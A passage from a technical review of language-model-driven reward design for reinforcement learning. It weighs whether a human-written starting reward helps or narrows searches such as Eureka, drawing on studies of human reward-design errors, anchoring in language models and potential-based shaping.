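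REvolve did best on every benchmark except HumanoidBench. No other method consistently beat the rest by more than the uncertainty in the scores.

The researchers then switched on 30 design choices one at a time, on nine tasks with five repeats each. Only four of them clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training
- giving the model a summary of the feedback
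- judging candidates by task success
- showing the model the last four turns of the search

Many of the others came from papers that had reported benefits from them in their own systems. A human starting reward has the same kind of support, a gain in one system on a few tasks, so it calls for some caution. Unlike most of the 30 choices, though, it gives the search new information about the task. The most similar choice is a set of general tips on reward engineering, which did not clearly help. Another choice, starting each policy from the best earlier policy, carries over what an agent has learned but doesn't give the model a reward to revise.

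None of the 30 choices is a human starting reward, and the model that writes the candidates never sees the reference reward. The reference reward still affects most of the searches, because on MuJoCo, Assistax and HumanoidBench, the methods that use a numerical score rank candidates by how much of it the trained policy collects. A seeded search on those benchmarks would start from the same function that ranks its candidates, so the result would be hard to interpret.

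Meta-World would be a better place for the test because the methods there rank candidates by whether the policy completes the task, and the reference reward is a separate, shaped function. Four of its ten tasks still leave clear room for improvement: picking up and placing an object, pushing one, inserting a peg and opening a drawer. A seeded search could use one of its 40 training runs for the reference reward and the other 39 for revisions, while an ordinary search could use all 40 for its own candidates.

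Even in this test, the model might already have memorized the human reward. A search from scratch would then not really be from scratch, and showing the model that reward would make less difference than it would on a new task. Ma and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using benchmarks too new to feature much in GPT-4's training data. BIRD's tasks are public, and its developers acknowledge that information about them may have leaked into the models they used. They also found that the generated rewards were much closer to the reference rewards than random ones were, which could reflect leakage or just the resemblance between sensible rewards for the same task. A test that avoids this problem needs tasks whose human rewards have never been public.

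## What human designers know and what they get wrong

Ma and colleagues argue that a human-written starting reward helps because choosing the state variables that matter for a task, such as the position of a kettle's spout, takes mostly common sense, while turning those variables into a reward takes experience with reinforcement learning. In a search that starts from a human's reward, the person would therefore supply the variables and GPT-4 would supply the formula.

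The two published revisions fit this explanation, because GPT-4 kept every variable in the human reward and changed only how the reward used them. But on Kettle it also kept the person's rule that both hands must be close before the bonus applies, and that rule is part of the reward's design, not just a choice of variables. On CatchUnderarm, the human reward included the object's orientation, which the fitness function ignores, so a person's choice of variables isn't always a good guide to the score.

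If the explanation is right, a human reward should help most where the relevant variables are hard to find in the code. Eureka's prompt already includes the code that defines the observations, so a person hardly needs to point out a variable with a name like "kettle_spout_pos" to GPT-4. The hardest case in the paper is probably a humanoid in the simulator MuJoCo, where the observation is a single array of 376 numbers, explained only in a comment. Ordinary Eureka's reward still produced a forward speed of 7.68, against 5.92 for the official human reward. But the benchmark dates from 2016, so GPT-4's training data may have included rewards for this humanoid, and Ma and colleagues did not run a seeded search on it.

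The explanation also implies that a list of variables alone should help almost as much as a full reward. To test this, researchers could run three searches on the same task, giving GPT-4 nothing in the first, the names of the human reward's inputs in the second and the whole reward in the third. Ma and colleagues ran only the first and the third. Their L2R baseline received a list of the relevant objects for each Dexterity task, such as the pen, its cap, the palms and the fingertips. But L2R couldn't write its own formulas, so its poor results don't show whether such a list would have helped Eureka.

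### Eureka's rewards against the experts' rewards

The idea that people are poor at building rewards draws on Eureka's main comparison, in which its rewards reportedly outperformed human-written ones on 83 per cent of 29 tasks, or 24 tasks. Ma and colleagues also report that Eureka matched or beat the human-written reward on all nine IsaacGym tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks. That total is also 24, so the 83 per cent seems to include ties.

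They put the average improvement at 52 per cent, using the normalised score

(Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|,

where "sparse" is the result of training directly on the fitness function. The score is 1 when Eureka matches the human reward. It can become very large when the human reward is barely better than the sparse one, because the denominator is then close to zero. One Eureka reward for opening a cabinet scored 11.98. To limit the effect of such outliers, Ma and colleagues set every score above 3 to 3 and every score below 0 to 0 before averaging.

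Even with the cap, the average is a poor measure of improvement on a typical task. If Eureka had scored 3 on eight tasks, 1 on sixteen and 0.8 on five, the average improvement would also be 52 per cent, although Eureka would have beaten the human reward on only eight tasks.

People might not think of a formula like the cabinet reward, which is a sum of three terms. Two reward the gripper for being near the handle, and each is at most 1. The third is exp(20 × drawer opening), which reaches about 2,400 at the opening of 0.39 that counts as success. A designer who tries to keep the terms in balance, as Eureka's standing advice recommends, would be unlikely to write this. Across the steps of a training run, the cabinet reward's values had a correlation of −0.30 with those of the human reward.

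Across the IsaacGym tasks, Eureka's rewards correlated less with the human ones as the tasks became harder. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that human rewards are further from optimal on hard tasks. They may be right, but a low correlation alone doesn't show it, since very different rewards can train similar behaviour.

Ma and colleagues regard the reference rewards as expert work, but the people who wrote them may have been capable of better. People build benchmarks to compare learning algorithms, so a reward only has to make the task learnable, and a task that stays difficult is useful. The designers of Dexterity had 20 tasks to cover and little reason to keep improving a reward that partly worked. On Kettle, for example, an expert who saw the same training log as GPT-4 would probably have noticed that something was wrong.

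Eureka also had the advantage of selection, since it kept the best of up to 400 candidates per task. The human rewards had a smaller advantage from the tuned training settings. A fairer test of skill would give an expert the same fitness function, logs and number of training runs.

Practitioners don't seem to think their rewards are optimal. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92 per cent said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. According to Ma and colleagues, the survey also found that 89 per cent considered their rewards sub-optimal.

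### Mistakes in combining the variables

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Each had an hour to train the best agent they could in a version of Singh and colleagues' food-and-water world, where the score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

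The participants didn't have to work out which variables matter, because the only two available were hunger and thirst. The study is therefore a fairly clean test of the second skill in Ma and colleagues' explanation, and the participants did badly at it. Booth and colleagues computed the best possible policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it was also a best policy for the task. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53 per cent of participants had written a reward that was wrong for at least one layout.

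One participant reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty and worst to be both, and chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The reward function ranks the best and worst states correctly. But according to Booth and colleagues, the best policy under it is to drink forever. An agent that stays at the water collects 0.3 on nearly every step without ever eating. Reaching the food can take nine steps in this world. Thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step, so on a trip that long the agent would become thirsty before it arrived about 61 per cent of the time, and it would then lose 1 per step on the way back.

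The participant had judged how good each state is at a single moment, but the agent maximises the sum of rewards over many steps. Booth and colleagues found that 83 per cent of participants thought this way, while only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up. They consider judging states this way the main cause of the invalid rewards. They also found that 97 per cent of participants added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the simple reward for not being hungry.

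The 53 per cent comes from one small grid world and one hour of work, so it shouldn't be read as an error rate for professional reward design. The type of mistake matters more for a reward search. A reward like this one can work in the layouts its designer tried and fail in others, and a search will detect this only if it scores policies in the layouts where the reward fails.

### Designing for one environment at a time

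People may find it easier to get a reward function's weights right when they have fewer trade-offs to consider at once. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) tested this with participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In the first study, a robot had to cross five grid worlds with different mixes of terrain. In the second, a robot arm had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Participants saw the target path and adjusted the reward weights with sliders until the robot followed it.

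Each participant designed rewards in two ways. In joint design, they looked for one set of weights that worked in all the environments. In independent design, they set the weights separately for each environment, and a statistical method then inferred a common reward from the separate ones. This method builds on inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what its author wants. In environments the participant had not seen, the researchers measured *regret*, the true reward the robot loses by following the participant's design instead of the best path.

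Averaged over the two studies, independent design took 51.4 per cent less time and led to 69.8 per cent less regret. The F statistics below measure the difference between the two methods relative to the remaining variation in the data, so larger values are stronger evidence of a difference. Independent design did better in every comparison.

| | Grid worlds (30 people) | Robot arm (60 people) |
|---|---|---|
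| Time | F(1,30) = 4.61, p = .04 | F(1,59) = 10.97, p < .01 |
| Regret | F(1,30) = 10.32, p < .01 | F(1,59) = 38.66, p < .0001 |
| Regret, with inference added to joint design | F(1,30) = 15.33, p < .001 | F(1,59) = 54.68, p < .0001 |
| Ease of use | F(1,30) = 33.63, p < .0001 | F(1,59) = 40.76, p < .0001 |

Independent design had two advantages, the separate environments and the statistical inference, so Ratner and colleagues also applied the inference to the joint rewards (third row). Independent design still had lower regret.

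In further grid-world studies, the advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. The two ways of working came out about equal with all five types, because participants had to balance everything at once anyway, and with only two, because the trade-off was trivial. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

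As in the food-and-water study, participants received the right variables and only had to weigh them. They also saw the correct path, while real designers have to decide what they want from the robot. Still, the results suggest that a person's several narrow rewards may contain more useful information than one general reward. Eureka's first batch has room for 16 candidates, so a person could supply several such rewards, but Ma and colleagues tried only one human reward per task.

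### Rewards fitted to one learner

Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to the algorithm its designer used. To measure this, Booth and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm, on 5,196 rewards in the food-and-water world and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores. They then changed either the learning rate or the discount factor, which determines how much future rewards count, and ranked the rewards again.

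They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, so how well a reward ranked under one setting was almost no help in predicting how well it would rank under another. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because each score was an average over only ten agents. But the largest differences remained when the researchers repeated the comparisons with 1,000 agents. A reward that gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise led to 87,000 to 102,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 at 0.99.

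Changing the whole algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues used 107 rewards that their study's participants had written to compare Q-learning with three neural-network algorithms. The correlations between the rankings of the rewards ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with the algorithm DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031 with it. The submitted rewards may have suited the participants' own algorithms and settings, which this comparison replaced with its own.

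A human reward's past success is therefore a good reason to start a search from it only if the search trains its policies in the same way. Eureka's experiment met that condition, but someone who uses an old reward with a new algorithm may be starting from one that is little better than a plausible reward picked at random.

### Telling a good reward from a bad one

A person seeding a search may also have several rewards to choose from. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) studies whether practitioners can choose among them by reading them, and whether a measure of agreement with human preferences helps.

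Their measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, applies Kendall's tau to recorded behaviour. A person ranks a set of trajectories from best to worst, and the reward ranks the same set by total reward. Without ties, the coefficient is

(P − Q) / (P + Q),

where P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and Q the number that they put in opposite orders.

Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that assigns 10 to a safe trip, 0 to staying parked and −50 to a crash. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten gets 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car, while most people would prefer the parked car. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, which gives a coefficient of 4/6, or about 0.67. Each number looks reasonable alone, and the problem appears only in the sum, as with the reward for drinking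 forever.

In the study, 11 practitioners compared pairs of rewards for the food-and-water world, and many of the rewards came from Booth and colleagues' data. When they saw only the rewards and a ranking of 12 trajectories, they picked the reward that trained better policies 65 per cent of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. They succeeded 93 per cent of the time with the coefficient, and 95 per cent with an added plot of the two rankings. They also reported a lower mental workload. They took about half as long with the coefficient, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

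These success rates are probably higher than a designer could expect in practice. The researchers produced the "expert" ranking from the task's own score, which they also used to judge the trained policies, so the coefficient was a good guide to the right answer. A real expert's ranking would be less reliable, and making it would take time that the study did not count. The practitioners also chose between finished rewards rather than writing their own. Still, the low success rate without the coefficient is a warning against choosing a starting reward by reading its code.

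Once the trajectories exist, computing the coefficient requires no training runs, and EvoNav screens its first candidates in much the same way. But the coefficient can't replace training, because it measures how well a reward reflects what people prefer, not how easily an agent can learn from it. A sparse reward, for example, could agree perfectly with the expert's ranking and still be poor for training.

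## How a starting reward can narrow the search

Even a human-written reward that is good enough to start from can worsen the final result if the search settles on that design and misses a better one of a different kind. The rule that picks the winning candidates and the language model that writes them could each cause this.

### Greedy selection

Eureka revises only the best reward of the latest batch, so it tends to discard promising designs that still need work. Suppose 95 per cent of the rewards GPT-4 writes for some task belong to one familiar family, and the other 5 per cent belong to a family that could reach a much higher success rate after some tuning. The chance that a batch of 16 fresh candidates includes at least one from the better family is 1 − 0.95^16, or 0.56. For 80 fresh candidates, it is 0.98.

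Suppose the first reward from the better family scores only 0.2 because its weights are still wrong. In a search from scratch, 0.2 may be the best score in the batch, and Eureka then revises that reward. But if the batch also contains a human starting reward that scores 0.33, Eureka drops the new reward without trying revisions that might raise its score.

Eureka's actual human start narrows the search more in one way, because the human reward replaces the whole first batch and the better family can appear only later, among the revisions. A candidate from that family then competes with up to 15 other revisions of the human reward, and those may already be much better than the original. On CatchUnderarm, for example, the human reward scored 0.33 and its best first revision scored 0.64. GPT-4 may also write fewer unfamiliar designs when it has the human code in its prompt. If the share of candidates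 from the better family fell from 5 to 1 per cent, the probability of finding at least one in four rounds of 16 revisions would be 0.47.

Eureka is also less restrictive because it builds each round on the winner of the round before, which doesn't have to beat the human reward. Chang and colleagues criticise this rule because Eureka can lose a good reward after one bad round. But it also lets the search move away from the human design even if the score drops temporarily. A search that always revised its best reward so far would return to the human reward until something beat it.

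A machine-written reward can displace a new draft in the same way, since any draft from the model that scored 0.33 would also have replaced the one that scored 0.2. The risk from a human-written reward is greatest when it scores well above the model's own first drafts, which is also when it is most useful.

In one case from Chang and colleagues, every reward in their system's first batch scored zero on LiftUnderarm, a task from Dexterity. The system kept some of these failures and showed them to the language model, which then wrote a reward that worked, and later revisions improved it a lot. A human reward with even a little success would have ranked above all the failed drafts, so a search that started from one might have lost them. But the researchers picked this single case as an illustration, and they don't show that the later rewards depended on the failed ones.

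### Anchoring in language models

A search can also narrow because the model stays close to what it has just read. Psychologists call this tendency *anchoring* and first described it in people. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o for it by asking for predictions, such as a share price, with either a low or a high hint. In 151 of 162 comparisons, the answers were higher with the higher hint. Telling the models to ignore the hints did not solve the problem.

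Newer models are less susceptible but not immune. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, asked, for example, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. They measured the effect with the anchor index,

|median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|,

which is 0 if the anchor makes no difference and 1 if the answers move as far apart as the anchors. In other questions, the anchor was an irrelevant number, such as the result of a slot machine. Across both kinds, they found clear anchoring on 22 to 61 per cent of the questions, depending on the model. The two reasoning models had the lowest rates, 22 and 25 per cent.

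Somebody probably tried several values before choosing the numbers in a human-written reward, so a model may be right to stay near them. The bigger concern for a reward search is that reading one complete design may make a model consider fewer alternatives.

In *When Context Hurts*, Vigraham (2026) tested this on software design. Teams of five Claude Sonnet 4 agents worked on ten tasks, and Vigraham measured the share of each task's known design trade-offs that a team discussed. Some teams also received material from an earlier team that had done the same task. The table shows this share for two of the tasks, a rate limiter (which caps the number of requests a program accepts) and a Kubernetes operator (which manages software on a cluster of computers).

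| Material provided | Rate limiter | Kubernetes operator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Finished code | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Full discussion | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Rejected alternatives | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| An unrelated document | 0.39 | 0.47 |

When given no material, teams working on the rate limiter nearly always built the same standard solution and discussed almost nothing else. Any added text made them consider more options. Teams working on the Kubernetes operator already considered many options without it, and most of the material from earlier teams led them to consider fewer.

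Vigraham concludes that the direction of the effect depends on how much a team explores without help, and reports a correlation of −0.82 between that baseline and the largest gain from any material. But most of that correlation comes from the rate limiter task. Across the other nine tasks, the published figures give only about −0.2. Vigraham also calls finished code the strongest anchor, but on those nine tasks the full discussions lowered the share more than code did, by an average of 0.115 compared with 0.078.

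A follow-up experiment comes closer to a seeded reward search, because the agents' task prompt included a standard implementation and an instruction to extend it. The share of trade-offs discussed fell from 0.28 to 0.11 on a task scheduler but stayed at 0.44 on a cache. Adding the rejected alternatives had helped a lot with the rate limiter, but it didn't help with the scheduler or the cache.

If reward design works the same way, a human reward would widen the search if the model's own drafts for the task all look alike, and narrow it if they vary. Someone with a human reward could check whether the drafts vary by asking the model for a batch of rewards without showing it the human one, then comparing the code, which requires no training. But Vigraham's study can't show whether a wider search finds better designs, since it counts the trade-offs that agents discussed and doesn't score the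 results. It also uses a single model both to do the tasks and to judge the discussions.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, tested five language models on a search with scores. The models chose experiments in batches from fixed sets of options, such as combinations of a catalyst, a solvent and a temperature, and saw all earlier results before each choice. They kept choosing experiments close to those already in the prompt. Models with reasoning switched on stayed closer to their earlier choices than all but one of the statistical methods compared. The exception changes a single element of the best candidate so far.

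The models mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of their reasoning traces, but a stronger stated intention to explore was not associated with more novel choices. Explicitly telling the models to explore did not change any measure of exploration. Removing the earlier results from the prompt and giving the model access to them only through a statistical tool made its choices about as exploratory as those of Thompson sampling, a standard method designed to try uncertain options. The effect on performance was mixed, possibly because staying near good results is a sensible strategy on some of the datasets.

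Akke and colleagues also found that the models changed their beliefs too much in response to new results, especially the first ones. When Eureka starts from a human-written reward, the first result GPT-4 sees is the result of that reward. On Kettle, GPT-4 then kept the structure of a reward that almost never succeeded, even though Eureka always advised it to rewrite such rewards completely. This resembles the failed instruction to explore.

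Making the model's output more random is another possible fix, but it may not help much. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had three models choose between two options 100 times in a row. When both options gave a reward with probability 0.25, the models chose the same option at least 80 times in 90 to 97 per cent of runs at the least random setting. In another test, one option gave a reward three times as often as the other. The most random setting made Gemini 2.5 switch much more, but its average number of rewards fell from 74 to 50, about what random choice would get. The models answered with a single letter and could not reason first, so the result may not apply to a model that plans a reward function.

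None of these five groups studied reward functions, and a reward search differs from their tasks in ways that could matter. Eureka's prompt contains one earlier reward with a detailed training log, not a long history of results. It also asks for an improved version, so the model is partly following instructions when it stays close to the original.

### What revisions change

Reward searches themselves provide some evidence of this. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that each additional round of revision brought smaller gains. It suggests this is because most rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients without changing the structure much. If so, the structure of the reward that wins the first round is likely to persist through later rounds.

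These searches had no human reward to start from, so the model's own first draft can determine the structure of later rewards just as a person's can. Starting from a human reward changes which structure the search keeps. A search from scratch picks the best of 8 or 16 drafts, while one that replaces the whole first batch with a human reward keeps the structure the person wrote.

The loss depends on how much the search benefits from having many drafts to choose from. The same researchers varied how Eureka spread 80 candidates over five rounds on the ten Meta-World tasks. One schedule began with 40 fresh drafts and shrank to 5 per round, while another began with 5 and grew to 40. Their task success differed by 0.01 on average, well within the noise. On the three hardest tasks, the schedule that began with 5 drafts did at least as well as the other. So giving up most of the first batch would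 probably do little harm on these tasks.

The result is limited, partly because most of the ten tasks were easy enough for nearly any schedule to solve. Five drafts are also still more varied than one. The size of the first batch would matter more on a task where only 5 per cent of drafts belong to the best family.

### Distance from the human reward

If human designs held searches back, rewards that resemble them might do worse. Ma and colleagues compared the values of Eureka's rewards with those of the human rewards on the nine IsaacGym tasks. Most of the correlations were weak and a few were negative, including −0.30 for the cabinet reward, yet most of these Eureka rewards outperformed the human ones. Ma and colleagues conclude that Eureka can find design principles that run counter to human intuition. Since none of these searches started from a human reward, the result shows that good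 rewards exist far from the human design, but not that a seeded search would miss them.

A plain correlation can also exaggerate the difference between two rewards. Suppose one reward gives a robot a point for reaching a target, and another also adds a small bonus for each step closer and subtracts the same amount for each step away. On most steps the first reward is zero and the second isn't, so their values may be only weakly correlated. But the total of these bonuses and deductions depends only on where the robot starts and ends, so they don't change which behaviour is best.

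EPIC, short for equivalent-policy invariant comparison, corrects for this. It first removes *potential shaping*, which means any term of the form

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where Φ gives every state a score and γ is the discount factor. Over a whole attempt, these terms largely cancel out and leave the best policy unchanged. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between what remains of the two rewards over a sample of steps and converts it to a distance,

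D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance D is 0 when the two rewards differ only in shaping and scale, about 0.71 when they are unrelated, and 1 when they are exact opposites. The correlation is ρ = 1 − 2D², so a distance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports EPIC distances for four methods, comparing the best reward from each round with reference rewards that the language model never received. Two of the methods are Eureka and CARD. The third, RDA, has a model judge images of the trained policy, and the fourth, for the racing game Gran Turismo, compares pairs of recordings. The correlations in the last column are calculated from the distances using the formula.

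| Rewards compared with the reference | EPIC distance | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, RDA and CARD on Meta-World | about 0.2 | 0.92 |
| Gran Turismo method on Meta-World | about 0.3 | 0.82 |
| Random rewards on Meta-World | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| All four methods on MuJoCo | 0.3 to 0.45 | 0.82 to 0.60 |
| Random rewards on MuJoCo | 0.74 | −0.10 |

Further rounds did not generally bring the rewards closer to the reference. On Meta-World, the distance fell significantly between the first and last round in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. On MuJoCo, the rewards from Eureka and RDA moved slightly away from the reference. Only CARD's moved closer, mainly on two tasks where its first rewards had been almost unrelated to the reference.

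Closeness to the reference also did not predict success. The rank correlation between a reward's distance from the reference and its policy's score was −0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on MuJoCo, although it reached −0.4 and 0.4 on individual tasks. This counts against the idea that resembling a human reward either helps or harms. But nearly all the rewards on Meta-World were close to the reference, so the data provide little evidence about very different designs.

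The two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that machine-written rewards have become more like human-written ones since 2023. Ma and colleagues correlated the raw values, including any potential shaping, on IsaacGym tasks with rewards written by GPT-4. They used steps from a training run, many of which come from a policy that is still learning. The EPIC study used other tasks, a newer model and steps from a policy that was already competent. On such steps the gripper approaches the object, grasps it and moves it to the target, and almost any sensible reward goes up. Two rewards can agree there and still differ in the clumsy situations that a policy gets into early in training, which determine whether it learns.

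Random rewards are also a weak comparison. A second person's reward for the same task would be a more informative one. If two people's rewards were also about 0.2 apart, the machine-written rewards would be as close to the reference as another human design.

Researchers could easily measure the narrowing directly by running the same search with and without a human-written start and calculating the EPIC distance from the human reward to each final reward. If the seeded searches produced rewards that were much closer to the human one but no better, the start would have narrowed the search without any benefit. Ma and colleagues print a few revisions from their seeded searches, but they compare the seeded and unseeded searches only by score. The seeded searches scored higher.

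### Human influence without a human reward

A search from scratch is also shaped by human influence. The model has learned to write code from human examples, which probably include many reward functions. Its drafts use familiar devices, such as exponentials of a distance, penalties for large actions and weighted sums. People also wrote the task description, chose and named the variables in the environment and tuned the training settings.

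On public benchmarks such as Meta-World and MuJoCo, the model may even have memorized the reference reward. It could also come close to that reward by following common conventions, or because the task leaves few sensible alternatives. An EPIC distance of 0.2 could result from any of these.

Akke and colleagues used a method that could help separate a model's memory of answers from its general knowledge. They ran their searches with the full chemical names, then with neutral labels and the chemical properties, and finally with neither. Performance was often similar with and without the names, which suggests that the models worked from the properties rather than simply recalling the answers. They dropped one dataset from the main results because the models had memorised it. Researchers could test reward searches in a similar way by renaming the task and its variables and checking whether the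 model's rewards stay as close to the reference.

A comparison between a seeded search and a search from scratch therefore compares one person's reward with patterns the model learned from many people's code. On a standard task, the two may be nearly the same, in which case the human start adds little and narrows the search little. On an unusual task, the person's reward may be the less conventional of the two. It might then, like the extra material for the rate limiter, steer the model away from its default.

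### Searches that keep several designs

The simplest way to keep a reward search from committing to one design too early is to restart it, as Eureka does by running five independent searches per task. Restarts help less if every search begins with the same human reward. In the invented example, starting two of the five searches from the human reward and three from scratch would still produce 48 fresh drafts, with a 0.91 chance that at least one belongs to the better family.

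REvolve splits its rewards into groups called islands. Each new reward is a mutation of one parent or a combination of two parents from the same island, and it joins that island only if it scores at least the island's average. A reward that scores below the best one overall can therefore survive on an island with a low average. A human reward placed on one island would raise the average there but not on the other islands.

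RF-Agent arranges the rewards in a tree, in which each revision is a branch of its parent. It chooses what to revise next by balancing how well a branch has scored against how often the search has already tried it, so a neglected branch gains priority as the leading one receives more revisions. RF-Agent also requests structural changes and weight changes separately, partly to stop the search from only adjusting numbers.

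R2E, by Chang and colleagues, has three roles. The Explorer looks for new designs, the Guardian refines the best reward, and the Evolver combines good ones. In the second round, 12 of 16 candidates come from the Explorer, but by the fifth round none do. Since R2E's pool holds five rewards, a new reward only has to beat the fifth-best to stay in the pool.

The roles changed what the model wrote. On AllegroHand, in which a robot hand turns an object, the Explorer's rewards averaged 4.9 and varied widely, while the Guardian's averaged 18.8 and the Evolver's 17.7. Akke and colleagues found that telling a model to explore has no effect, but the Explorer gets a more specific task, which is to look for behaviour that two good rewards overlook and write terms for it. Its low and variable scores don't prove that its designs were new, because bad versions of familiar designs would produce the same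 pattern. Chang and colleagues did not measure how far the Explorer's rewards were from the ones in its prompt.

They compared the methods on six IsaacGym tasks with the same language model and the same number of candidates. The table gives average human-normalised scores, recalculated from their results for each task.

| Method | All six tasks | Without the cabinet task |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
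| REvolve | 1.97 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

Chang and colleagues report an average of 1.85 for REvolve, which doesn't match their task scores for it. Much of the apparent advantage comes from the cabinet-opening task, where the human reward's low score of 0.12 inflates the normalised scores. Without that task, the order stays the same but the gaps are much smaller. Chang and colleagues also designed R2E and chose its settings.

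Keeping more designs can lower the success rate. When Chang and colleagues enlarged the pool from 5 rewards to 16, the success rate on a task with a pen fell from 0.90 to 0.56. With the number of candidates fixed, a search with a larger pool spends more of its revisions on weak rewards. A pool of 3 also did worse than a pool of 5.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports more independent tests, with mixed results. REvolve, modified to use the benchmark score in place of people's ratings, led in these tests. This may be evidence in favour of islands, but REvolve also differs from Eureka in other ways, such as combining two parents. Adding two islands or a population of 16 to other methods did not clearly help. RF-Agent did not consistently beat Eureka.

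The same researchers also built two methods, ERA-U and ERA-S. Each ranked above all the published methods of its kind, and ERA-S came first overall. Both select greedily, keeping the current best reward until another beats it. A human starting reward would block unfamiliar designs for longest under this rule. The researchers developed the methods on four of the Meta-World tasks, but the ranking held when they left those tasks out. Because both methods include several other changes, their success shows that a search can do very well with greedy selection, but not that greedy selection is best. Neither method started from a human reward, though, and a search that picks its first parent from eight drafts needs less protection against narrowing than one that gets a single design.

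As a precaution, someone with a human reward could enter it as one of the 16 candidates in the first batch instead of replacing the whole batch with it. In the invented example, the other 15 would include the better family with probability 0.54, barely below the 0.56 for a full batch. The search would also have to keep at least two parents, or a human reward that won the first round would still eliminate the rest. EvoNav keeps a population but lacks this protection, because the language model derives the initial candidates from the human template.

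## Methods that correct or ignore a poor human reward

A person's reward can also stay as written while the training procedure sets how much it counts. Most methods that do this need a second reward that measures the task itself, such as one point for reaching a goal. This *task reward* may be too sparse to train on alone, but its total over an attempt can serve as the fitness function. The human reward then only has to help the agent earn the task reward, and the methods differ in how they handle a human reward that doesn't help.

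### Potential-based shaping

Potential shaping, which EPIC removes before it compares two rewards, is also a way to give an agent human advice. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that it can't change which policy is best. The designer sets the potential Φ(*s*) to show how promising each state *s* looks, and a step from *s* to *s′* earns the task reward plus γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*). Over an attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted extra reward is

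[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. The final state has a potential of zero by convention, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The return of every policy that starts in the same state changes by this amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same.

A grid world from *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) shows why this matters. The agent gets 100 for reaching the goal, and a misleading human reward adds 50 each time it enters the centre square. The problem also occurs in a smaller grid of three states in a row (start, middle and goal) with γ = 0.9. In the last column of the table, the middle state has a potential of 50 and the other two have a potential of zero.

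| Route | Task reward only | With a plain bonus of 50 | With a potential of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 90 | 140 | 90 |
| Back to the start once, then to the goal | 72.9 | 163.4 | 72.9 |
| Back and forth forever | 0 | 263.2 | 0 |

With the plain bonus, the best policy never reaches the goal. With the potential, entering the middle adds 45 to the reward and leaving it one step later subtracts 50. Discounting reduces that 50 to 45, so going back and forth gains nothing.

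Wiewiora (2003) showed that for Q-learning, this kind of shaping is equivalent to a choice of initial values. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the long-run reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step it corrects the estimate by a fraction of the error

r + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*),

where the maximum is over the next actions *a′*. Now compare an agent that learns with shaping and an agent that learns without it but starts with every estimate higher by Φ(*s*). In the first agent's error, the potentials in the reward cancel the difference between the two sets of estimates, so both agents make the same corrections. Within any state their estimates differ by the same amount for every action, so they also prefer the same actions.

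The agent then starts from the human advice. If the designer gives the middle a potential of 50, the agent values the middle at 50 before it has tried anything. If the designer knew the true values, 100 for the middle and 90 for the start, each correct step would earn 0 and the step back would earn 0.9 × 90 − 100 = −19, so the agent could immediately tell a good step from a bad one.

Bad advice doesn't change which policy is best, but the agent has to unlearn the advice, which may take longer than the training run. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise warns that learning can still suffer even when the best policy stays the same.

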